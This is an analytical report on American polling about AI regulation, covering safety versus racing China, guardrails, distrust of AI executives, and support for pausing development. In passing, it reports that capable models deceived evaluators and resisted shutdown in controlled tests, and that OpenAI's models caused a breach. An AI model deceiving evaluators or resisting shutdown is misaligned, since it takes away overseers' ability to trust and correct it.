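The polling company Change Research asked about this trade-off more directly than Quinnipiac did. In its survey of 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that even on those terms, more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, though they were less favorable than Democrats and independents.

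A year earlier, from March 23 to 28, 2025, Change Research had asked 2,299 registered voters about stricter rules that might make American companies less competitive globally. A majority of voters in each party favored them. Most voters in that survey also wanted to maintain America's lead and slow down China's AI development. Swartz concludes that people hold both priorities and mostly choose safety when they have to give one up. The results support this, within limits. Respondents were told that the lead *might* go to China, so someone who thinks this unlikely can choose strict rules without expecting to give up much. Naming China may also have made Republicans more reluctant, since a majority of them were in favor in 2025 and Swartz describes the 2026 result only as more for than against. But a year had passed, and the questions differed in other ways.

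Fox News mentioned China in the question it asked 1,001 registered voters in a national survey from December 12 to 15, 2025. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm jointly directed the survey, drawing the sample at random from a national voter file, and about a quarter of the interviews took place online. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten voters favored developing AI carefully to manage potential risks to the United States, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The careful option did not mention that the United States might fall behind, though respondents could infer this from the other option, so the question is a weaker test than Change Research's.

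Fox News surveyed another 1,002 registered voters from May 15 to 18, 2026, and got almost the same split on a different question. When asked what AI regulation should prioritize, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). This question asked about the aim of regulation and did not mention China, so the two results do not show that opinion on the December question stayed the same.

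The two Fox News questions produced similar totals, but the age pattern reversed. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to favor the careful approach. In May, 66% of voters under 30 put the public interest first, compared with 88% of those 65 and over. China may well be the reason. In Pew's survey, 56% of adults aged 65 and over considered US leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. Older voters may be cautious about innovation in general but less so when the alternative is losing to China, while younger voters may care less about the race. The two questions differ in too many ways to prove this.

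Time reported that in an earlier AI Policy Institute poll, from June 2024, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a careful, controlled approach over moving as fast as possible to be "the first country" to get extremely powerful AI. The institute had defined the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. That gave people who worried about foreign threats a reason to choose caution, so the question did little to test whether they would accept another country taking the lead.

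### The survey that changed minds

The best evidence that China can weaken support for safety comes from a 2024 survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project. The same people answered a question on AI policy before and after considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States, and 19% preferred policies that allow it. Afterwards, 50% preferred limits and 33% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible, which reduced the lead for limits from 47 points to 17.

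The same people answered both times, so a difference between samples cannot explain the change. The change was not confined to one party's voters, and support for limits had started out almost identical among Republicans (66%) and Democrats (64%). More respondents agreed (43%) than disagreed that the Chinese Communist Party becoming the world leader in AI was a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home. Many people evidently see a Chinese lead as a safety problem in itself.

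The 16-point drop probably overstates what a mention of China would do in an ordinary poll. Asking the same question twice invites people to reconsider and shows them which consideration the pollster expects to matter. The survey also raised the Chinese threat without giving equal time to the dangers of moving fast. The project was interested in persuasion as well as measurement, and in a note on how to use the data it pointed out that the Chinese threat can soften support for restrictions, though it acknowledged that rapid development was still a minority position. At least 10% of respondents considered a Chinese lead the greater risk but did not choose speed, since 43% held that view and only 33% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible.

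### Would a slower United States be less safe?

The argument for speed is partly about safety. Advanced AI can find weaknesses in software and could help an attacker make weapons. American rules apply to companies operating in the United States, so if they slow those companies while China's continue at full speed, the most capable systems may end up with a government that Washington cannot regulate. Americans would then have safer domestic AI but face greater danger from abroad. Trump has also used a version of this argument against state laws. Fortune (2026) reported that he called it too risky to let states clutter the regulatory field during a race with China.

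Some evidence supports the premise that China would not slow down too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a 2025 paper on regulation and the AI race, cites law professor Angela Huyue Zhang's argument that China's lenient regulation may give its AI firms a short-term advantage over American and European ones. The paper also notes that China endorses general principles of responsible development but warns against any framework that might contain its own progress. In the America's New Majority Project survey, 74% of respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI.

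Supporters of stricter rules reply that a lead is of little use if the leader cannot control its own systems, because an unsafe system endangers the country that built it. In controlled tests, the most capable models have deceived evaluators and resisted shutdown, according to the AI Policy Institute, and such failures would matter far more in defense or critical infrastructure. OpenAI's models caused the Hugging Face breach without Chinese involvement.

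*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A government with a secret program might look much the same from outside. But if China is concentrating on other uses of AI, American companies could take more time over their most powerful models without letting China reach superintelligence first.

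The trade-off between safety and leading in innovation depends largely on how long the delay would be. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos, a model able to find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software, to a vetted group of defensive partners. Supporters of speed can point out that those defenders had a head start only because an American company built such a model first, and supporters of standards can answer that the company was able to hold back a general release while it was ahead. Both points are valid but limited. A review of a few weeks would use up little of a lead, but a halt of several years could erase it. Quinnipiac and Gallup asked only about slower development, so respondents may have imagined anything between the two.

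The choice also leaves out ways to compete with China that do not involve American companies going faster. The United States can restrict exports of AI software and hardware to adversaries, which 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, the widest party gap in that survey. It can also agree on common standards with friendly countries so that fewer competitors gain from American caution, which 55% supported and 26% opposed. Gallup's respondents preferred developing AI with a broad coalition of allies (42%) to working with a few close allies (19%) or alone (14%). Voters were more divided when Fox News asked in May about coordinating regulation with other countries: 51% were in favor and 49% preferred that the United States act independently. None of these measures would bind China, so they would reduce the trade-off but not remove it.

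### How much support falls when China is named

The table compares the choices for which both shares are known. The last column leaves out people who did not choose.

| Poll | Date | Alternative to safety or caution | Safety | Alternative | Safety, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2025 | Developing AI as quickly as possible | 80% | 9% | 90% |
| Fox News | May 2026 | Promoting innovation | 80% | 19% | 81% |
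| *Trump and AI* | September 2026 | Innovation | 76% | 12% | 86% |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Staying at the forefront of AI innovation | 81% | 14% | 85% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Helping US companies develop AI quickly, after a mention of foreign competitors | 69% | 19% | 78% |
| Fox News | December 2025 | Rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% | About 80% |
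| America's New Majority Project, first answer | 2024 | Rapid development | 66% | 19% | 78% |
| America's New Majority Project, after considering China | 2024 | Developing AI as quickly as possible | 50% | 33% | 60% |

The effect of mentioning foreign competition is small across separate polls. In the four recent polls that did not mention it, 81% to 90% of people who chose between the two picked safety, compared with about 80% when Fox News named China. Other differences in wording could account for the entire gap of about 1 to 10 points. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, mentioning foreign competitors reduced support no more than warning about red tape did.

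The 16-point fall in the America's New Majority Project survey is an outlier, most likely because respondents had to think about China before answering again, rather than just hearing it mentioned. A campaign that kept talking about China might produce a similar fall, at least until its opponents replied. A cleaner test would randomly split one sample and mention China to only half of it, which none of these comparisons did.

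If Quinnipiac's result moved as far as the 2024 one did, 65% would still choose safety and 28% would choose the alternative. Naming China could therefore plausibly cut the lead for safety from 67 points to 37, though this is only an illustration, since opinion may have hardened since 2024 and the starting points differ. Support for safety would probably fall most among Republicans and older people, who attach the most importance to American leadership in Pew's survey.

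## Guardrails from the United States, and distrust of AI company leaders

In the September poll, 74% of adults said it was very important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, and 17% said it was somewhat important. Three percent answered "not so important" and 4% "not important at all". The 91% quoted in news reports combines the "very important" and "somewhat important" answers.

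About four in five of those who considered guardrails important chose "very important" rather than "somewhat". More than ten times as many people chose "very important" as chose the two dismissive answers combined. In Verasight's June survey, only about six in ten supporters of independent review backed it strongly. The scales differ, though, and calling a goal very important takes less commitment than strongly backing a particular proposal.

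People can also call any number of things very important, but AI does less well when they have to pick a few. In October, the progressive polling project Navigator Research asked Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Twenty-one percent included AI, up from 7% in December 2025, but 61% included inflation and the cost of living, 44% jobs and the economy, and 41% health care. Most people who consider guardrails very important probably want Washington to deal with other problems first.

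### Against what, from whom and at what cost

Respondents had to imagine for themselves what dangers the guardrails would address. When Navigator Research asked people for their top two concerns about AI, 44% chose safety and security, a category that ranged from scams to AI threatening humanity. Thirty-five percent chose the economy, and the same share chose effects on society, such as fake content. In the summer, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 69% expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security. A privacy law would also be a guardrail, but it would not help contain a rogue AI agent.

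"The United States" could mean Congress, a federal agency or the states. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in February and March which level of government should lead AI regulation, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states and 33% were not sure.

Quinnipiac also mentioned no drawback to guardrails, whereas its question on safety standards at least raised the possibility of slower development. Respondents choose guardrails by a wide margin when the alternative is no regulation, as the AI Policy Institute's forced choices showed. The result was much closer when Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in March to compare two risks. Forty-three percent thought it riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation, 33% thought it riskier to impose strict rules that might allow a country like China to take the lead, and 23% were not sure. Someone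 who thought strict rules were riskier could still want some guardrails, so the 43% does not contradict the 91%. But the near-unanimous support for guardrails evidently does not extend to strict rules when the question mentions a drawback.

### Who the distrust is aimed at

Three percent of adults had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had not so much, and 45%, the largest group, had none at all.

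Many of them probably had no particular executive in mind. In January 2026 the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, published a poll of 1,801 people in which 44% had no opinion of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, compared with 18% for Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Altman was viewed favorably by 26% and unfavorably by 30%. The breaches that OpenAI's models caused in the summer may have made him better known and less popular since then.

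Giving respondents an explicit way to decline also affects the results. In March the Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether the people or organizations leading AI development represented the respondent's interests. Five percent said they did, 47% said they did not, and 46% chose the option of not knowing enough. Although trusting someone is not quite the same as feeling represented by them, some of the 74% who expressed distrust in September might have chosen such an option too. But ignorance does not account for the distrust, since 64% of people who felt they knew a great deal about AI said its leaders did not represent their interests, compared with 29% of those who felt they knew hardly anything.

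Many people think AI companies have both good and bad intentions. CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults in mid-May what the companies were trying to achieve by encouraging the use of AI. Seventy-eight percent thought the companies wanted to give themselves more power, and the same share thought they wanted to replace human workers. But 71% thought they wanted to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% thought they wanted both power and these advances.

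The distrust extends beyond AI developers. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of adults trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, close to Quinnipiac's 24% for AI company leaders. Gallup's figure was 31% in 2025 but lower in 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30, the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41% in a year.

### Does distrust explain the demand for rules?

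Distrust of AI company leaders cannot fully explain the support for guardrails in Quinnipiac's poll. Ninety-one percent of adults considered guardrails important, while 76% either distrusted the leaders or gave no answer. Even if everyone in that 76% considered guardrails important, the other 15 points must have come from the 24% who had at least some trust in the leaders. That means at least six in ten of those who had some trust wanted guardrails, though sampling error makes that minimum rough.

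Testing the link properly requires asking the same people both questions. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyzed an online survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. They combined several questions into scores for trust in AI companies, trust in governments, trust in AI technologies and perceived risk. They used regression to estimate how each score related to support for slowing AI development, holding the other scores and various personal characteristics constant.

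People who trusted AI companies more tended to support a slowdown less. Each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with 0.27 standard deviations less support. When the researchers added perceived risk to the model, that figure fell to 0.14, while each additional standard deviation of perceived risk was associated with 0.49 standard deviations more support. For bans on advanced AI, the effect of trust disappeared once the model included perceived risk.

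People who distrust AI companies also tend to think AI is dangerous, and the sense of danger seems to matter more. The two are hard to separate completely because the score for trust in companies included a question on whether developers could control all current and future versions of their AI. Someone who answers no is describing a risk as well as a lack of trust. The survey also measured both attitudes at the same time, so it can't show which came first.

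Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked a question closer to Quinnipiac's and found no clear link with trust. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States, on whether AI requires regulation. Neither trust in technology firms, trust in government, nor political ideology significantly predicted the answer. Support for regulation was higher among people who saw AI as risky and among those who knew more about it. These results pool all seven countries, so they may not show a link that exists only among Americans.

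The two studies may differ on trust because they asked about different policies. Someone who trusts AI companies has a reason to oppose slowing them down but can easily accept that AI needs some regulation. Quinnipiac's guardrails question is closer to asking about regulation than about a slowdown, so fear of AI probably explains more of the 91% than distrust of executives does.

American data on expectations support this. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 83% of people who expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country thought the government had done too little to regulate it, as did 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. The second figure is rough because only 7% of the sample, or about 90 people, were so optimistic, but it suggests that many enthusiasts also want more rules. Navigator found that 57%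 of people who said they loved the technology wanted more regulation.

### Is the government doing enough?

In April 2025, 69% of adults told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate the use of AI. By March 2026, 74% of adults said so, as did 59% of Republicans, whose party held the White House. The 5-point rise is barely statistically significant, since the threshold is a little over 4 points if the 2025 poll was as precise as the 2026 one.

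The rise also partly reflects a drop in the share of people without an opinion, from 16% to 13%. Among those with an opinion, the share saying "not enough" rose from 82% in 2025 to 85%.

In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 people, conducted from February 17 to March 20, 2026, 65% said the government had done too little, 9 points below Quinnipiac's figure. Quinnipiac interviewed people from March 19 to 23, so events are unlikely to explain the difference, and it is too large to attribute to sampling error.

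| Poll | Date | Too little or not enough | Enough or about right | Too much | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | April 2025 | 69% | 15% | Not offered | 16% |
| Annenberg | February–March 2026 | 65% | 26% | 8% | 1% |
| Quinnipiac | March 2026 | 74% | 13% | Not offered | 13% |
| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | 68% | 22% | 8% | 1% |

The most likely cause is the difference in answer choices. Quinnipiac asked whether the government was doing enough or not, with no middle option. Annenberg offered "about the right amount", which people with no strong view could safely choose. It also conducted most of its interviews online, where people couldn't tell an interviewer that they didn't know. Annenberg had a "too much" option as well, while people with that opinion would have had to tell Quinnipiac that the government was doing enough.

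Annenberg's own figure rose 2.5 points by the summer, which could be chance. The center interviewed 1,241 of the same people both times, which allows a more sensitive test, but even among them the change fell just short of statistical significance. Both organizations therefore found a large and fairly stable majority for more regulation, with at most a slow increase. Navigator found in October that 66% wanted more regulation, up 6 points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less.

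### Who should write the rules

Navigator then asked people to pick the three entities they trusted most to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and the AI industry came first with 48%, followed by a new federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration with 33%. AI companies and an international organization each got 21%, and 17% trusted none of the options. The 21% for AI companies is close to the 24% in Quinnipiac's poll who had at least some trust in AI company leaders.

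Independent experts were clearly the most popular choice, but just over half of respondents didn't choose them, even though they could pick up to three options. There may be less agreement on who should regulate AI than on the need for regulation. In Gallup's 2025 survey, respondents were likewise almost evenly split on whether the government or companies should write the rules.

Lundgren and Tallberg tested the choice between those two with an experiment. They showed people pairs of invented proposals and asked which they preferred. To estimate the effect of each feature separately, they randomly varied whether the proposals aimed at safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Americans favored government over firms but had no clear preference between national and international rules,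 so the words "the United States" in Quinnipiac's question seem less essential to its appeal. Across all seven countries, however, who developed the proposals mattered less than their aim. Proposals for safety had a 12-point advantage over those for innovation, while government proposals had an advantage of about 3 points over those from firms.

The experiment didn't include an independent body as an option, so it can't show whether experts would have drawn more support than the government. Either way, experts can write a standard and test a model against it, but they can't fine a company or stop a release unless a law gives them that power or the company agrees to it.

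### National rules from a government people doubt

Most Americans, however, do not expect the government to do the job well. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports answers to a May survey question on whether US government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately. Six percent said it certainly would, 26% said it probably would, 47% said it probably would not and 20% said it certainly would not. If public views were the same in May and September, at least 58% of adults want the United States to establish guardrails but doubt that its policies will ensure appropriate use.

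The two views conflict less than they seem to. CBS News asked for a prediction, and people who think the government is doing too little have good reason to be pessimistic. "Make sure" is also a demanding standard that few laws in any field meet. Some of the doubt concerns the party in power. Eighty percent of Democrats expected government policy to fall short, compared with 47% of Republicans, and Ortutay and Sanders reported that 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in the autumn.

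But the doubt predates Trump's second term. In the 2023 survey that Bullock and colleagues analyzed, when Joe Biden was president, trust in governments as part of the system around AI averaged 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly below the 3.4 for companies. Yet agreement that governments have the power to enforce AI regulations effectively averaged 4.8, above the midpoint of 4. Respondents seem to have doubted governments' intentions or judgment more than their power.

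People who trusted governments less were, if anything, more likely to support slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28), probably because people who distrust governments also tend to distrust AI companies. But among people with similar trust in companies and in AI, those with more confidence in governments were more supportive of a slowdown. This comparison used a broader score that included belief in governments' power to regulate.

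The distrust is likely to matter more once rules exist and someone has to declare a model safe. A company's assurance would mean little to most of the 74% who distrust AI leaders, and a federal agency's approval might not satisfy people who doubt government policy. Independent assessors have the best chance of convincing both groups, though their independence would depend on who appoints and pays them. But even they would not satisfy everyone. Quinnipiac found that 91% of adults want guardrails, and Navigator found that 17% trust none of the bodies on its list to regulate AI, which implies that at least 8% hold both views.

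## Stop, slow down or continue: what people want AI companies to do

In September, Quinnipiac gave people four options for what AI companies in the United States should do and asked which came closest to their own thinking. Thirty percent chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% chose slowing down. The remaining 23% gave no answer or chose one of the other two options, presumably keeping the current pace or going faster.

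Together, the 30% of adults who chose stopping and the 47% who chose slowing down make up 77%. That is a fair count of the people who want a change of pace, but no single policy has 77% support. Opponents of a halt can just as accurately say that 70% of adults did not choose to stop. Both sides need the same 47% to claim a majority. Sampling error matters little here, because slowing down leads stopping by 17 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points on that lead and about 3 points on the 30%.

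The total who want companies to stop or slow down resembles what other pollsters found without offering a halt as an option. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% wanted speed, even if that led to mistakes. In the December 2025 Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025), 80% favored careful development and 20% favored rapid development. Roughly the same large majority favors caution in all three polls, so offering a halt seems to divide this majority without making it much larger.

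### What each answer would require of a company

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a model called Astra on September 3, 2026, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence. Quinnipiac's first option would stop development but not use. If OpenAI had stopped in this sense after the release, customers could have kept using Astra, but the company would have had to end work on any more powerful successor.

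The halt would last until safety "can be evaluated". Taken literally, this requires only that a reliable test exist, not that any model pass it. Many respondents probably understood it as "until the systems are shown to be safe". That could take much longer, and some researchers doubt that anyone could ever show it conclusively.

Slowing down has no condition or end date. A company could add less computing power with each new model, wait longer between releases or test for longer. It could also postpone one launch by three weeks and truthfully say it had slowed down. Regulators would need a way to measure pace before they could enforce such a policy.

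Slowing down can be a stricter policy than stopping. If evaluators needed two months, a company that stopped for them would lose far less time than one that doubled the time between its models for several years. Respondents had no timetable to compare, so most probably judged each option by how drastic it sounded.

According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Meta and OpenAI each said in 2025 that they would halt development of technology they could not operate safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The office complains that none of them has taken meaningful steps to back this up. Under those commitments, each company judges for itself whether it must stop. The 30% of respondents who chose Quinnipiac's first option wanted companies to stop now.

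Quinnipiac asked only about companies in the United States, so respondents who chose stopping may not have assumed that Chinese developers would stop too. Since 69% of adults also considered it important to stay ahead of China, at least 46% wanted both to stay ahead and to have U.S. companies slow down or stop.

### The pull of the middle

When a list of options runs from mild to drastic, people without a settled opinion tend to avoid both extremes, because a moderate answer feels easier to defend and commits them to less. If Quinnipiac's options besides stopping and slowing down were to continue and to speed up, slowing down was one of two moderate choices, and the only one for people who were at all worried.

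The option to slow down could attract people who disagree with each other. One might be slightly uneasy about AI and want a little more testing. Another might welcome a halt but think it will never happen. A third might just have heard that company leaders were calling for a slowdown. Quinnipiac asked which option came "closest", so choosing to slow down did not mean rejecting a halt. Some of the 47% would presumably have supported a halt if slowing down had not been an option.

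The order of the options may also have affected the answers. People who hear a list over the phone remember the last items best and choose them somewhat more often. Stopping comes first in Quinnipiac's release. If the interviewers always read the options in that order, the 30% for stopping may be slightly low.

Shortly before, on September 18, CBS News published *Will AI harm humans?*, whose headline finding was also that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were optimistic about scientific advances and worried about jobs, and more pessimistic than optimistic overall. Two pollsters got the same result within two weeks, so Quinnipiac's exact wording probably doesn't explain why slowing down came out ahead. But a moderate option attracts people in any poll that includes one, so the agreement doesn't show how many people would reject a halt.

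### Too fast, too slow or about right

The AP-NORC Center asked people to judge the current pace of AI development, not to recommend what should be done about it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults thought AI in the United States was developing too fast, a view held by 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% considered the pace about right and 8% too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). AP-NORC drew its respondents from a randomly recruited panel and interviewed them online and by phone.

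The 64% who called the pace too fast in AP-NORC's poll is 13 points below Quinnipiac's 77% for slowing down or stopping, and sampling error would account for only about 4 of those points. If both polls are accurate, at least 13% of adults would tell companies to slow down or stop but would not call the current pace too fast. Much of this gap may come from the middle option in each question, which was "about right" in AP-NORC's poll and slowing down in Quinnipiac's. People who avoid extreme answers would then have lowered the figure for caution in AP-NORC's poll and raised it in Quinnipiac's.

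AP-NORC's result also gives a rough upper limit on support for a halt, because few people who are content with the current pace would want companies to stop. Support could exceed that limit, since someone might be comfortable with today's progress and still want companies to wait before building something much more powerful.

Opinion on the pace of AI seems to have changed little during 2026. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that in February 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% about right and 2% too slowly, with 16% not sure. In July, YouGov surveyed a panel of volunteers and reported 63% too quickly, 24% about right and 2% too slowly. AP-NORC's figure in late September was not clearly higher than Pew's in February, which suggests that the Hugging Face breach and the warnings that followed it did not alarm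 many people who were previously content with the pace.

Among people who gave an opinion, 65% said "too fast" in AP-NORC's poll, compared with 75% in Pew's. This is probably because Pew gave people an easy way to say they were unsure, not because people had become more relaxed. Without that option, many people who have no view will choose "about right".

AP-NORC also asked how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Smaller majorities gave that rating to minimizing environmental harm and growing the economy, as did about half for promoting technological innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China. Republicans and Democrats largely agreed on human control, workers and innovation, as Labow notes, but not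 on the environment or foreign competition.

People who put human control first could still support any of Quinnipiac's four options. Some may think companies can't keep control without stopping, and others may think better monitoring is enough. Some people who worry about workers would still want slower AI even if it were proven safe. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. If a halt ended with a safety evaluation that found those trucks perfectly safe, his problem would get worse.

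### The Sanders and Casar proposal

On the day OpenAI released Astra, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill that would pause work on advanced AI until a new federal regulator was operating and had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. The bill would also permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligent AI. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence.

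The ban could cover more than its name suggests. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, it would apply to systems that surpass human intelligence or could overthrow governments, and to systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Some existing models have resisted shutdown in controlled tests, so a strict regulator might argue that the ban already applied to them. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty", which normally means the forced dissolution of a firm. The new agency would have cabinet rank and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. The United States would seek international agreements and use export controls to deal with foreign developers.

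The condition for ending the pause also differs from Quinnipiac's. Companies would wait for an agency and its rules, not just for a way to evaluate safety. Congress would have to create and fund the agency, which would then have to hire experts and write the rules. That could easily take more than a year, even if a good safety test already existed.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal, and 68% supported it while 25% opposed it. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that support was 72% among Democrats, 70% among independents and third-party voters, and 63% among Republicans. The results came out on September 9, just one day after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone, so few if any of the respondents can have been reacting to his warning.

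The 68% is support for two policies combined, a pause and a ban on superintelligence, and Quinnipiac's 77% also combines two policies. Respondents who wanted to ban superintelligence but let other work continue had to accept the pause or reject the whole proposal. Banning a machine that surpasses people and resists being switched off is the easier part to support, so the pause alone might have had less support. Sanders and Casar had not released the bill's full text when they announced it, so respondents were judging an outline. Even so, 63% support among Republicans is high for a proposal from two of the most progressive members of Congress.

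### A pause until AI is proven safe

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause since 2023, got a similar result a year earlier. Its *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development. The research firm Bryson Gillette ran the survey from September 29 to October 5, 2025, reaching 2,000 adults by text message and through an online panel. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 points, but that figure leaves out the effect of weighting, so the real margin is larger.

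Respondents rated each approach separately, and at least 37% supported both the pause and slow development. Slow development therefore led by only 9 points, compared with 17 in Quinnipiac's poll, where people had to choose between them. The main difference between the surveys is that the pause had more than twice as much support when people could support both.

The institute's interest in the result does not seem to have badly distorted the questions. Before rating the approaches, respondents read descriptions of expert-level AI, which performs as well as skilled human experts across many tasks, and superhuman AI, which far exceeds the best people at nearly all mental work. The descriptions noted that supporters expect great benefits and critics warn of serious risks. Respondents then judged a list of benefits and a list of risks. Eighty-three percent considered curing diseases a good reason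 to develop expert-level AI, while no more than 64% considered any listed risk a good reason not to. But the respondents had just spent several minutes thinking about machines that might escape control or cause human extinction, which people answering a telephone poll about AI companies may not have had in mind.

The survey also asked respondents to choose one position. For superhuman AI, 64% wanted companies either never to develop it or to do so only after confirming that it can be controlled and made safe. For expert-level AI, 56% chose one of those two positions. The 64% consists of 30% who thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and about 34% who chose the conditional answer. That second group is close in size to Quinnipiac's 30%, and both questions offered milder positions. Because this survey's list included an outright prohibition, waiting for proof of safety was one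 of the moderate options. The question also concerned a technology that most people regarded as still to come, so supporting a delay did not mean telling companies to drop their current work.

Verasight asked 1,509 adults a simpler question from July 30 to August 4, 2025. According to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% favored a temporary pause on systems that can outperform people at most tasks until stronger regulations are in place, including 36% who strongly favored it. Another 16% opposed the pause and 17% were not sure. The question attributed the idea to "some experts" without mentioning that other experts disagree, which probably raised support a little.

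### How many people want a halt

The table lists these results with two from the AI Policy Institute's forced choices of June 2026.

| Poll | Pollster's or sponsor's stake | Answers offered | What would stop, and until when | Share for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Favors safeguards | A ban or mandatory safeguards | Systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe | 21% |
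| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | None obvious | Four options on pace | Powerful systems, until their safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Favors safeguards | A ban or no regulation | Systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe | 63% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Campaigns for a pause | Support or oppose | Advanced AI, until proven safe | 64% |
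| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Campaigns for a pause | Several positions | Superhuman AI, forever or until confirmed controllable and safe | 64% |
| Verasight, 2025 | None obvious | Support or oppose | Systems that outperform people at most tasks, until stronger regulations exist | 67% |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Progressive | Support or oppose | Advanced AI, until a regulator sets rules, with superintelligence banned for good | 68% |

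The results fall into two groups, with none between 30% and 63%. In the top two rows, respondents could choose a milder form of caution than stopping. In the other rows, either they had no such choice or waiting for proof of safety was itself a fairly moderate answer. The content of the options matters more than their number. The AI Policy Institute offered two options both times, yet support for the same temporary ban was 42 points higher when the alternative was no regulation, which only 17% preferred.

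The description of the pause had surprisingly little effect on support. 64% supported a pause until systems are proven safe, and 67% supported one until regulations are written, even though proving a system safe is far harder than writing regulations for it. Most people apparently respond to the general idea of waiting until someone has dealt with the danger, and pay little attention to when the wait would end. Policymakers therefore can't tell from these polls how long people want a pause to last or what should end it.

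The sponsor also explains little of the difference between results. Verasight's result is within 3 points of that of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a pause, and the lowest figure in the table comes from an advocacy group that favors strict oversight. Sponsors influence results mostly through their choice of format, since an organization that wants to show support for a halt will get the highest figure by asking about a halt alone.

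Quinnipiac's 30% is the best single estimate of how many adults prefer a halt to anything milder, because the poll is recent, used a random sample and gave respondents a real alternative. The estimate may be somewhat high, given the AI Policy Institute's 21%, though that figure came from likely voters in a volunteer panel before the Hugging Face breach, and "ban" is a harsher word than "stop". It may also be somewhat low, given that 36% strongly favored a pause in Verasight's survey. A range from a fifth to just over a third covers all three figures.

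About two-thirds of adults would accept a halt if it were proposed without an alternative. If they include everyone who chose stopping in Quinnipiac's poll, another 34% to 38% of adults prefer something milder but would accept a halt. Most of this second group probably come from the 47% who wanted companies to slow down. Some may also come from the remaining 23%, because some people tend to agree with whatever a survey question proposes.

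This second group's support is likely to be fragile. A pause on development would affect most people little at first, since the chatbots they already use would stay available, and 46% of adults in the Future of Life Institute's survey used AI tools at least weekly. But opponents would point to later harms, such as delayed medical treatments or a Chinese lead. Supporters of a halt also face a public that mostly doesn't expect one. In the same survey, 67% expected companies to develop superhuman AI, and only 23% expected the government or technical obstacles to prevent it.

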